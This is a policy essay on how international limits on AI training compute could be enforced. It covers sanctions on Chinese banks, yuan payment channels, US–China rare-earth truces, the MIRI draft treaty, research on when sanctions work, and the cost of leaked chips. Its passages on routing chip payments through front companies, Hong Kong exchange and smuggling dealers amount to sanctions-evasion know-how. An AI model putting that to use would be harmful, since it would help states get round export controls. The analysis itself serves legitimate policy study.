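China could undermine a compute restriction by breaking it, or by selling chips to another state that breaks it and handling that state's payments. In either case, Washington would have to decide whether to close Chinese banks' dollar accounts. It has done this to small banks, such as Bank of Kunlun in 2012 over Iran and Bank of Dandong in 2017 over North Korea, but never to a large one.

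### A bigger target than Russia or Iran

China shipped about 15% of the world's goods exports in 2024, compared with around 2% for Russia before it invaded Ukraine and less than 1% for Iran. The world's four largest banks by assets are all Chinese, and together they held about $23 trillion at the end of 2024, roughly forty times as much as Sberbank held before the war. International regulators include all four on their list of banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system, which has never included a Russian or Iranian bank.

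Chinese banks hold about $1.5 trillion of foreign assets, many of them in dollars. If one of the big four lost its New York accounts, American retailers would struggle to pay factories that banked with it. Chinese companies could miss payments on their dollar debts, and foreign banks that had lent to the sanctioned bank would face losses. In *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis* (2023), the Atlantic Council and the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at immediate risk.

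The Treasury could exempt ordinary trade, as the EU exempted gas payments through Gazprombank. But the more trade it exempts, the easier it becomes to disguise a $310 million chip purchase as exempt trade.

China has a lot to lose too. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials met bankers in April 2022 to ask how the country could protect its overseas assets from sanctions like those on Russia, and that nobody at the meeting had a good answer. This fear gives Washington leverage even if it imposes no sanctions. China's largest state banks have followed American sanctions on Iran, North Korea and even senior Hong Kong officials to keep their access to dollars, according to The Edge Singapore's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*.

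Washington risks much less by sanctioning a small bank than a large one, but the threat of sanctions no longer deters a bank that has already been cut off. Once Bank of Kunlun had lost its dollar accounts, it had little reason to refuse Iranian business. The Edge Singapore reports that Beijing routed Iran-related transactions through Kunlun to shield the larger lenders.

### Paying for chips in yuan

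Suppose the front company in the earlier example offers its Malaysian reseller yuan instead of dollars. The $310 million bill comes to about 2.1 billion yuan, which the front company holds at a bank in Shanghai because its government has sold oil to China. The Shanghai bank can send the payment through the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which China's central bank launched in 2015. Unlike SWIFT, which only carries payment messages, CIPS also moves the money.

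The Shanghai bank is a direct participant, so it has its own account in CIPS. The reseller's bank in Kuala Lumpur is probably an indirect participant and relies on the account of a direct participant, such as Bank of China. CIPS deducts 2.1 billion yuan from the Shanghai bank's balance and adds it to Bank of China's. Bank of China then credits the Kuala Lumpur bank, which credits the reseller, and the whole payment is completed without a New York bank.

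CIPS still depends on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large proportion of its transactions (FXC Intelligence, 2026). A foreign bank without its own CIPS connection typically uses SWIFT to reach the direct participant through which it accesses CIPS. If the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect the big Chinese banks, they could still exchange messages with one another through CIPS, but many of their foreign partners would first need a new connection.

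CIPS had 1,853 participants at the end of August 2026, including 211 direct participants, according to People's Daily Online (2026). It handled an average of 674 billion yuan ($99 billion) a day in May, according to FXC Intelligence. CHIPS, the main private system for large dollar payments, handles nearly twenty times that, but CIPS is still large enough for the chip purchase, which would be 0.3% of its average daily traffic.

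A bigger obstacle is that the reseller may not want yuan. Server builders and chip designers generally charge in dollars. The dollar accounted for 82.5% of trade finance sent over SWIFT in May 2026, against 7% for the yuan, according to Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026). If the reseller has to buy the servers, it must first exchange the yuan for dollars, most likely in Hong Kong, which handles three-quarters of SWIFT yuan payments outside mainland China. The deal still uses dollars, but the New York bank can't see the front company. It sees a Malaysian server company paying a server builder, which looks normal.

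China's capital controls are the other limit. Beijing restricts how much money can leave the country and for what purpose, so foreigners can't move yuan in and out as freely as dollars. Yuan deposits in the main offshore markets totaled about 1.6 trillion yuan, or some $220 billion, in early 2025, according to a report from the People's Bank of China, the central bank. That would easily cover one purchase, but it is very little for a currency that might replace the dollar. A sanctioned state that has earned yuan will find it easiest to spend them inside China. This is a nuisance when buying most goods, but it may not be for AI chips, because dozens of dealers in China already sell smuggled Nvidia chips and could accept an ordinary domestic transfer.

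### Digital yuan and small banks

Central banks have also tried to do without correspondent banks. In the mBridge project, the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia share a ledger on which they can issue digital versions of their currencies. A Chinese bank can send digital yuan directly to a bank in Dubai, and the ledger records the change of owner immediately. CIPS handles more in a day than mBridge had handled in total by late 2025, which the Atlantic Council put at around $55 billion, nearly all of it in digital yuan.

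China has since signed up 26 financial institutions for another cross-border platform, according to The Next Web's *China signs up 26 financial institutions for digital-yuan cross-border payments*. These links could grow quickly if Beijing wanted them to. But a central bank that runs a payment ledger can see who pays whom, so a sanctioned state could use the ledger to pay for chips only if the Chinese government allowed it.

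Paying through small banks with no dollar business, as Russian importers do, requires no new technology. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned two such banks near the Russian border, in Heihe and Suifenhe. China responded in August by banning its citizens and companies from dealing with two Lithuanian banks, according to the South China Morning Post. The Lithuanian banks said the ban would not affect them because they did not operate in China (Brussels Signal, 2025). A year later the EU penalised 14 Chinese companies over Russia, and China put 14 European companies on its export control list (Fortune, *China adds 14 European firms to export control list in tit-for-tat*, 2026). Both times, China hit the same number of targets as the EU had, which suggests that governments can act against minor Chinese banks and companies without starting a wider conflict.

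### The warning of April 2026 and the blocking order

The United States came closer to sanctioning large Chinese banks in spring 2026, during its war with Iran. On 15 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that two Chinese banks, which he would not name, had received letters about Iranian money. If the Treasury could prove that such money was flowing through their accounts, he said, "we are willing to put on secondary sanctions" (Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026)).

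The Treasury also wrote to financial authorities in China, Hong Kong, the UAE and Oman. One letter, quoted by Asia Times, cites the $9 billion in Iranian shadow banking that FinCEN had traced through New York in 2024 and says some of it came from "banks you supervise". The Treasury had passed the same information to the American banks that provide the correspondent accounts. This may have been the most effective part of the warning, since an American bank can question a Chinese bank's payments more closely without a public sanction for Beijing to retaliate against.

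China had prepared its legal defences. Since January 2021 its Commerce Ministry has been able to issue blocking orders, which forbid anyone in China to carry out a foreign sanction that the ministry considers unjustified. A June 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue those who harm them by applying foreign sanctions. On 13 April 2026, two days before Bessent spoke, the government added rules against "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". These include a list of "malicious entities" for foreigners who promote such measures. The rules also authorise surprise inspections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

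On 24 April the Treasury sanctioned Hengli, a large private refinery that it accused of processing Iranian oil. On 2 May China's Commerce Ministry issued its first blocking order, which required companies to ignore American sanctions on Hengli and four smaller refiners. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order also binds Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. A bank in Shanghai therefore breaks Chinese law if it freezes Hengli's account and risks American penalties if it serves Hengli. Companies can ask for an exemption if they would suffer exceptional hardship.

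In practice, Beijing was more cautious than its order telling companies to ignore the sanctions suggests. Shortly before the order, China's financial regulator privately told the largest banks to stop making new yuan loans to the five refiners, though not to call in old ones, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (in a story carried by The Edge Singapore). In effect, this told the banks to respect the sanctions for the time being.

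American banks face a further risk from Chinese courts. In July 2023 Haiyue, a state-controlled Chinese energy company, sent about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two American correspondent banks, but the money never arrived. The Treasury later sanctioned the trader as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the funds. Morrison Foerster reports that Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in early 2026 and that courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases. If Haiyue wins, a New York bank that freezes a Chinese company's payment for AI chips might have to pay the company the same sum in Shanghai.

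Hong Kong's banks are in the most awkward position. They need dollars, partly because the city ties its currency to the dollar. The large ones have closed the accounts of officials under American sanctions, including the city's leader. Beijing decided not to extend the 2021 law to Hong Kong after some banks objected. The April 2026 rules are also written for the mainland, but a pro-Beijing newspaper quoted by Asia Times argued that they should protect Chinese companies in Hong Kong too. The rules cover activities with a sufficient connection to China, so a Hong Kong bank with mainland branches can't assume it is exempt.

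Washington did not carry out its threat against China's big banks that summer. The Treasury announced a new campaign against Iran in August with nearly 60 targets, but none was a major Chinese bank. Several analysts quoted in *The U.S. declared an 'onslaught' on Iran. China's banks got a pass* (Tang and Amiri, 2026) attributed this to Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, planned for the next month. Sanctions experts told Raufoglu, in *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?*, that the campaign would work only if Washington acted on its threats.

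### Rare earths and the truces of 2025

China can also retaliate by withholding goods that other countries can't easily replace. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that go into the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and factory machines.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By May its magnet exports were about 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets.

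The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva on 12 May. The United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China cut its own from 125% to 10%. Few rare-earth magnets arrived from China afterwards, so the United States stopped sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up rare-earth export licences, and the United States lifted those restrictions. In July the United States also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a weakened AI chip whose sale it had stopped in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that this was part of the deal over magnets.

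The second round was about export controls. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed parties, which would have covered many of the subsidiaries that Chinese buyers use. On 9 October China announced that it would require licences for five more rare earths and for many foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, with special scrutiny for advanced chips. Trump threatened another 100% tariff. When he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and cut tariffs again.

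The Netherlands had a similar experience that autumn. On 30 September it issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China stopped exports of some Nexperia components on 4 October, European carmakers feared shortages, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November.

These cases suggest that the United States is unlikely to cut off a large Chinese bank in normal times. Washington gave up a far milder measure, a rule about subsidiaries, within six weeks. But China also made concessions, though it kept its April licensing system, so the episode is better described as mutual pressure than as an American defeat. China's threat to restrict rare earths may also weaken over time as new mines and magnet factories open elsewhere, though refining capacity takes years to build.

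### The H200 licences of January 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule implementing Trump's December decision to allow H200 sales to China. Until then, its default had been to refuse licences for such chips. Under the new rule, it would review applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance was below 21,000 and its memory speed was under a set limit. The H200 is below the performance limit, and the newer B200 is above it.

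Under the rule, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must keep them from military users. The seller can ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it sells in the United States. The US government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips' value as they pass through the United States.

For three years American officials had said that denying China such chips was a matter of national security. They then offered to license the chips, though nothing new about Chinese AI had made them less useful. A Chinese government deciding whether to wait out a payment cut-off could reasonably expect Washington to change its mind in the same way.

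It is less clear that Chinese pressure caused the decision to allow the chip sales. The decision came less than six weeks after the truce in South Korea, but Nvidia had lobbied for it, the Treasury stood to earn money, and some White House advisers argued that selling American chips would slow Huawei down. Washington also imposed the remote access rule of November 2026 despite the risk of retaliation, which suggests that Chinese pressure does not always decide American policy. That policy has been inconsistent rather than uniformly weak. Inconsistency may be nearly as bad for a financial sanction, because the target cannot count on either the pressure or the promised relief to last.

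### Does overuse weaken the dollar?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the standard account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks such as international payments tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by joining where everyone else already is. A state that has jurisdiction over a hub, and the laws and agencies to use it, can watch what passes through and shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. FinCEN's reports on Iran are an example of the first, and closing a correspondent account is an example of the second.

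Blocking payments can make them harder to monitor. When the US government cuts a payer off from New York banks, the payer looks for another route, and American investigators may lose track of it. That could make violations of a compute restriction harder to detect, since a payment reported by a bank may be the first sign of a hidden data centre.

Farrell and Newman also expected other states to try to escape. Jack Lew, then US Treasury Secretary, warned in 2016 that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the American financial system. In *The Proliferation of Sanction Regimes*, Giumelli (2025) finds that the number of sanctions has risen sharply since the 2010s, and argues that the responses, including Russia's and China's alternative payment systems, are helping to fragment the world economy.

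So far, most states have moved away from the dollar slowly, if at all. The dollar's share of reported central bank reserves has fallen from about 71% in 1999 to about 57%, but the yuan's share is only around 2%. The dollar was on one side of 89% of foreign-exchange trades in April 2025, up slightly from three years earlier. It made up 52% of the value of SWIFT payments in August 2026, compared with 3.3% for the yuan, according to Voronoi's *Charted* (2026). The yuan's share had been 4.7% in July 2024.

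SWIFT data miss some yuan payments. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, put the currency's share at 6–7% after including CIPS and transfers inside banks. He has an interest in a high figure, but the adjustment is sensible. Growth has slowed, however. The value of CIPS payments rose 43% in 2024, according to *Turning Chinese* (Light, 2025), but daily values in May 2026 were only 5% higher than a year before. They had jumped in March, when the war with Iran apparently increased demand for yuan to pay for oil.

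States under sanctions move away from the dollar much faster than the world average, as Russia did, because they have no choice. The average is therefore of little use in judging whether a sanctioned government could pay for chips. The dollar could keep its half of global payments for decades while such a government paid chip dealers in Shenzhen a few hundred million dollars' worth of yuan a year.

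## Sanctions in proposed AI agreements, and research on when threats work

The most detailed proposal for an international limit makes China a founding member alongside the United States, because China could undermine almost any compute restriction it opposed. Like other proposals, this one covers chips and monitoring in great detail, but it includes much less about what to do when a state refuses to comply.

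### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues wrote the November 2025 draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of AI far smarter than people. The draft would let anyone carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would first have to submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be banned. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

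Each member would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000) into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. States outside the agreement would lose all access to such hardware.

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation can file a complaint. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can ask the Council for an inspection, and the accused must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. These steps could take about six days, and 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in half that time. The procedure is therefore too slow to interrupt such a run on a hidden cluster, though it could still establish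 that a violation had taken place.

If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, "call for sanctions" or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A call for sanctions would not be binding, so each government would decide which payments its banks had to refuse. The draft borrows the power to call for sanctions from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can recommend measures to members and take serious cases to the United Nations.

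Article XII makes sanctions a normal step before force. Except in emergencies, a government should first try measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It can take a Protective Action against a member or non-member if it has "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. It doesn't need the Council's permission, but the Council reviews the action afterwards.

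The draft's rules for force are more complete than its rules for sanctions. A government that attacks a data centre must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop once the target meets them. Articles XI and XII set no such conditions for lifting sanctions. Members also promise not to answer a measured Protective Action, such as an air strike, with reprisals or sanctions. Read literally, the draft would let them retaliate against a member that imposes sanctions, such as a freeze on bank accounts. This is probably an oversight that negotiators could easily fix.

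In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the draft was in progress, Scher (2025) took the UN measures against North Korea as the model for sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes. Violators might have to become pariah states in the same way. The draft's notes acknowledge that this model has a weakness, because North Korea endured the sanctions and kept its weapons.

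### Three other proposals

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes the same ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. The ban covers developing, possessing and using models above the 10²⁴ limit.

A different approach is to reward states that regulate AI properly with access to chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without international safeguards. An International AI Agency would check whether each state regulated its largest AI projects properly. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that passed.

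*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it. Rather than imposing a fixed ban, the treaty would let development continue unless an institute judged the risk unacceptable.

| Proposal | What triggers a penalty | Who acts | Penalty |
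|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A finding by the US–China council, or credible evidence held by any member | Each member government | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Miotti | Not defined; members report suspected developers to the UN Security Council | Each member, within its own borders | None named against a state |
| Belfield | The agency does not find a state compliant | Countries that export chips | No state-of-the-art chips |
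| Scholefield and colleagues | A safety institute finds an unacceptable risk | Member governments | A pause in the model's development |

Belfield's penalty needs cooperation from the fewest governments, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the chip supply chain. It also doesn't need cooperation from banks. But like other export controls, it can be evaded by smuggling. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found chip smuggling relatively small, but Epoch AI's later estimates suggest otherwise. The proposal also relies on chips going out of date within a few years, which helps to preserve a lead but does less to enforce a fixed cap.

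The Conditional AI Safety Treaty penalizes projects, and it provides no further step if the responsible government refuses to stop one. Scholefield and colleagues put more hope in rewards, particularly trade and a share in the benefits of AI. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties had worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had some means of enforcement. They also describe a plan by Robert Trager and others in which an international body certifies states, and certified states must restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country that wanted to keep selling to certified states would then have to restrict its own trade with uncertified ones.

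### Who would sanction the United States or China?

None of the four proposals offers a convincing way to rule against the United States or China. MIRI's Council can't find either country in violation or order an inspection unless that country's own representative agrees. Under Miotti's treaty, reports go to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto, as do Russia, Britain and France. Scholefield and colleagues note that a safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The body most likely to find an American model too dangerous would therefore be an American government agency.

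An earlier version of MIRI's draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has a 15-member Council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the Council could rule against the United States or China. Someone would still have to enforce the ruling, and both governments would be less willing to join an agreement in which they could be outvoted.

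In practice, the United States and China would have to punish each other. China's best option is probably to withhold rare earths. The United States could cut off a large Chinese bank, which it has never done. Other countries have little financial leverage over either. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply American companies with chips and chipmaking machines. But Taiwan depends on American weapons, and the Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California.

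The more realistic penalty for breaking the agreement is that the other side resumes training. Knowing that this would restart the race may restrain both governments more than any sanction would. It would not deter a government that expects to win the race.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options in their notes but leave them out of the draft. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres to shut the chips down permanently, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. A switch acts faster than a sanction and doesn't disrupt ordinary trade, but each government would have to accept that its rival could disable its data centres, perhaps during a war.

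### How often sanctions succeed

The proposals assume that a government under enough economic pressure will give in. Researchers have counted how often this happens, with very different results.

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. Its 2007 edition covers 204 episodes since the First World War. Hufbauer and his colleagues scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if it scored at least 3 on both. By this measure, 70 episodes (34%) succeeded. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and 31% of the time when the aim was to weaken a country's military power.

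In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes among 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of the demands after a threat or use of sanctions, and had no more convincing reason to concede. Of the 40 cases, he concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18, the target had never really conceded in eight, six were trade disputes rather than sanctions, and three were too unclear to judge. That left five successes, or just over 4% of the 115 cases.

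Much of the gap arises because the researchers asked different questions. Elliott replied in 1998 that the original study had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, often alongside other measures, while Pape wanted to know whether they could replace force. Pape's question matters more to anyone hoping that a payment cut-off will make air strikes unnecessary. MIRI's draft backs sanctions with the threat of force, so the original study's more generous count is a fairer comparison. Even that count suggests that demands to give up a military advantage fail about two-thirds of the time.

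### Threats that never become sanctions

Both studies mainly examine sanctions that governments imposed, so they can miss threats that worked without any sanction. If South Korea abandons a project after an unpublished warning from Washington, for example, the case may never enter the data. The governments that are sanctioned are largely those that carried on despite a threat.

Studying only imposed sanctions can distort estimates of how well a sanctions policy works. Suppose 100 governments could break a compute cap. The threat of sanctions is public, 20 governments break the cap anyway, and sanctions later persuade two of them to stop. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 10%. But perhaps 60 of the 80 governments that complied had no interest in a large training run, and the threat deterred the other 20. Then the policy stopped 22 of the 40 governments that were tempted,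 or 55%. However, no one can observe how many of the 80 were uninterested. If all of them were, the threat would have deterred nobody and the data would look the same.

Later researchers tried to record threats as well as imposed sanctions. T. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and colleagues built a database called Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, which now covers more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005. Targets gave in to threats more often than to sanctions already in force, though the rate depends heavily on whether negotiated settlements count as successes. Daniel Drezner found a similar pattern in American threats over trade and regulation in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). Many disputes ended before sanctions began, and the threats in those disputes won larger concessions than imposed sanctions did.

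These results are encouraging for threats in general, but they come largely from disputes over matters such as tariffs, patents and fishing. Concessions in such disputes don't show that a government would give up something it considers vital. Officials also choose which threats to make, and they may avoid those they expect to fail.

### Nicholas Miller's finding on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found that sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way. But since the late 1970s, the threat of sanctions has deterred other states from starting one.

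According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. He dates the change to the late 1970s because American threats became credible then. Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology. The more a country depended on the United States economically or for security, the more likely it was to forgo a weapons programme. Sanctions looked useless because the governments that actually faced them were mostly isolated ones.

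South Korea and Taiwan show that dependence can sometimes stop a programme after it has begun. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. After American officials threatened its loans for nuclear power and its alliance with the United States, South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Soon afterwards Taiwan promised to end its sensitive work, but it secretly returned to it. It closed the programme in 1988, after one of its senior nuclear scientists defected to the United States with the evidence. In both cases the United States could threaten the country's protection from a hostile neighbour, which was more important than payments.

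Threats of sanctions can fail when they aren't credible, as happened with Pakistan. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, then restored it two years later because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The decline in new programmes has other possible causes. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in this period, and suppliers agreed on tighter export controls. Miller's evidence that dependent states were the ones that held back strengthens the case that sanctions contributed, although those states also had American protection and so less need for a bomb. Reviewers of Miller's later book in a roundtable for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, found the case for American sanctions persuasive. One of them, Julia MacDonald, called it "convincing and supported by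 a significant body of evidence".

### Which governments a compute threat would deter

If Miller's finding carries over to AI, a credible American threat should deter countries such as South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Gulf monarchies. Deterring them would matter because several can easily afford a large data centre. It would also involve little expense, since the United States might never have to impose sanctions.

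The threat of sanctions would do little to deter a government that is already isolated. Russia, Iran and North Korea have lost most of what the United States could take away, so a new designation over AI chips would barely change their position. The threat is also weak against a government that believes its survival depends on AI, even if it trades heavily.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in two ways that make deterrence harder. First, many developers have already started. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. For their makers and host governments, the cap is a demand to stop, and sanctions have rarely won compliance with such demands. Second, a nuclear programme takes years, which gives other countries time to find it and make threats, whereas a banned training run can take days. A government that expects to finish before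 anyone notices has less reason to fear the response.

The remaining difference makes deterrence easier, because most large training runs belong to companies, which usually have more to lose from sanctions than governments do. South Korea in the 1970s was giving up a nuclear weapon it thought it might need, whereas a government that orders a local company to train a smaller model mostly gives up profit and prestige, unless its army was counting on the larger model.

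### Relief and permitted compute

A threat works only if the target expects to be better off when it complies. Suppose a government values its forbidden project at *V* and would lose *C* if sanctions came. It expects sanctions with probability *p* if it continues and probability *r* if it stops, because the other side might impose them anyway or refuse to lift them. If it stops, it is also promised benefits worth *B*, which it expects to receive with probability *q*. It should stop when

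(*p* − *r*) × *C* + *q* × *B* > *V*

For example, suppose the project is worth $10 billion to the government and sanctions would cost it $20 billion. If the government puts *p* at 80% and *r* at 10%, stopping saves it an expected $14 billion, so it stops even without a reward. If it distrusts the other side and puts *r* at 40%, stopping saves only $8 billion, so it continues. An offer of permitted compute worth $5 billion, which it thinks has a 60% chance of arriving, adds $3 billion and makes stopping worthwhile again. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the calculation shows that harsher sanctions can't fully make up for distrust, because raising *C* makes no difference if *r* is as high as *p*.

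American promises of sanctions relief have become harder to believe since the United States left the Iran nuclear deal while Iran was keeping it. According to one observation in ISSF's roundtable, this "showed how tempting it is to defect" from another party's commitments. Miller (2019) recommends that relief be prompt and meaningful, with export credits and clear legal guidance on what business companies may do. Governments may also have to put nonproliferation ahead of their other disputes and lift sanctions they imposed for different reasons. For Russia, that could mean trading relief over Ukraine for limits on AI, which many European governments would refuse.

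If China also guaranteed the bargain, a country that complied could keep its trade with China even if a later American president broke the agreement.

Permitting some AI compute could also help enforce the limits, if civil nuclear power is a guide. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Civil programmes attract monitoring and give a country something to lose under sanctions. A state whose hospitals and banks ran on permitted AI servers would likewise have inspectors in its data centres and need foreign chips and repairs that sanctions could cut off.

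Servers used for permitted work can also carry out a forbidden run. Fuel from a civil reactor must be processed in a separate plant before it can be used in a bomb, but an AI chip needs only different software. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in place shortens the warning time before a state could break out of the agreement. Having states rent compute abroad instead would reduce this risk, but they would worry that the host might cut them off over an unrelated dispute.

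### Could a US–China coalition bring in everyone else?

Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, because the two countries lead in AI and have enormous influence over the rest. The two countries could offer security and access to permitted AI infrastructure, and use sanctions where those offers failed. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to join willingly once they understand the risks. They see no alternative to near-universal membership, because a Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and someone else might do so perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

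Miller's research supports this argument more strongly than the authors claim. The states least vulnerable to American pressure, such as Iran, North Korea and Russia, often depend heavily on China. If Beijing enforced the agreement, these countries would lose the protector that helped them withstand earlier sanctions. A threat from both powers would therefore influence many governments that a threat from Washington alone does not.

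The first objection is that the coalition may never form. Scher concedes that the political will is missing. Belfield considers an agency of American allies without China more likely, because of US-China rivalry, China's anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China would then be a target of enforcement, which would raise all the problems of sanctioning its banks. Scholefield and colleagues report that other researchers, including Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that any binding agreement is feasible soon and prefer to strengthen existing institutions.

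China's incentives may also change after it joins, because access to foreign chips is a good reason to stay only until it can make enough of its own. The United States would then have to consider whether China still needed the agreement.

A second objection applies even if both powers stay. The governments that hold out will tend to be those that reject the coalition's view of the danger. Scher argues that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, so building one brings no strategic advantage. There is little need to threaten a government that accepts this argument. But a government that expects to control a superintelligence may see the coalition as two leading powers protecting their own position, as critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long said of the nuclear states.

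The United States and China formed a limited version of such a coalition when they both backed UN sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons, partly because China would not push it to the point of collapse. China might accept more risk on its border to stop a dangerous AI project than it did to stop a nuclear bomb, but only if it believed the project threatened China too.

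## How much leakage a compute limit can bear

Even if the United States and China enforced a compute limit together, some chips would still reach a determined state. How much that matters depends on how many chips a forbidden training run needs:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × chip speed × share of that speed achieved)

cost = chips × price × (1 + mark-up)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that chips reach 40% of full speed during training. Each chip costs about $31,000 at 2025 prices.

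### Two training runs

One H100 performs about 10²¹ useful operations in 30 days, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time takes about 1,000 chips, which cost $31 million. In 100 days, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 290,000 chips, which cost $9 billion.

Both sizes appear in proposed treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with a fixed ban, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The largest known training run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If leading developers' runs have kept growing fivefold a year, 10²⁷ FLOP is now about a year behind the frontier.

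Suppose smugglers charge 50% extra and authorities seize 30% of the chips after the buyer has paid for them. The buyer can order replacements or train for longer with the chips that arrive.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days | 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed | 1,000 | 290,000 |
| Cost at the normal price | $31 million | $9 billion |
| Cost with a 50% mark-up | $46.5 million | $13.5 billion |
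| Cost of replacing seized chips, no mark-up | $44 million | $13 billion |
| Cost with both | $66 million | $19 billion |
| Training time if the buyer doesn't replace seized chips | 43 days | 143 days |

Even much stricter enforcement would not protect the lower cap. If authorities seized 90% of the chips, the state would have to order 10,000 to receive 1,000, at a cost of $465 million including the mark-up. To receive 290,000, it would have to order 2.9 million, at a cost of $135 billion.

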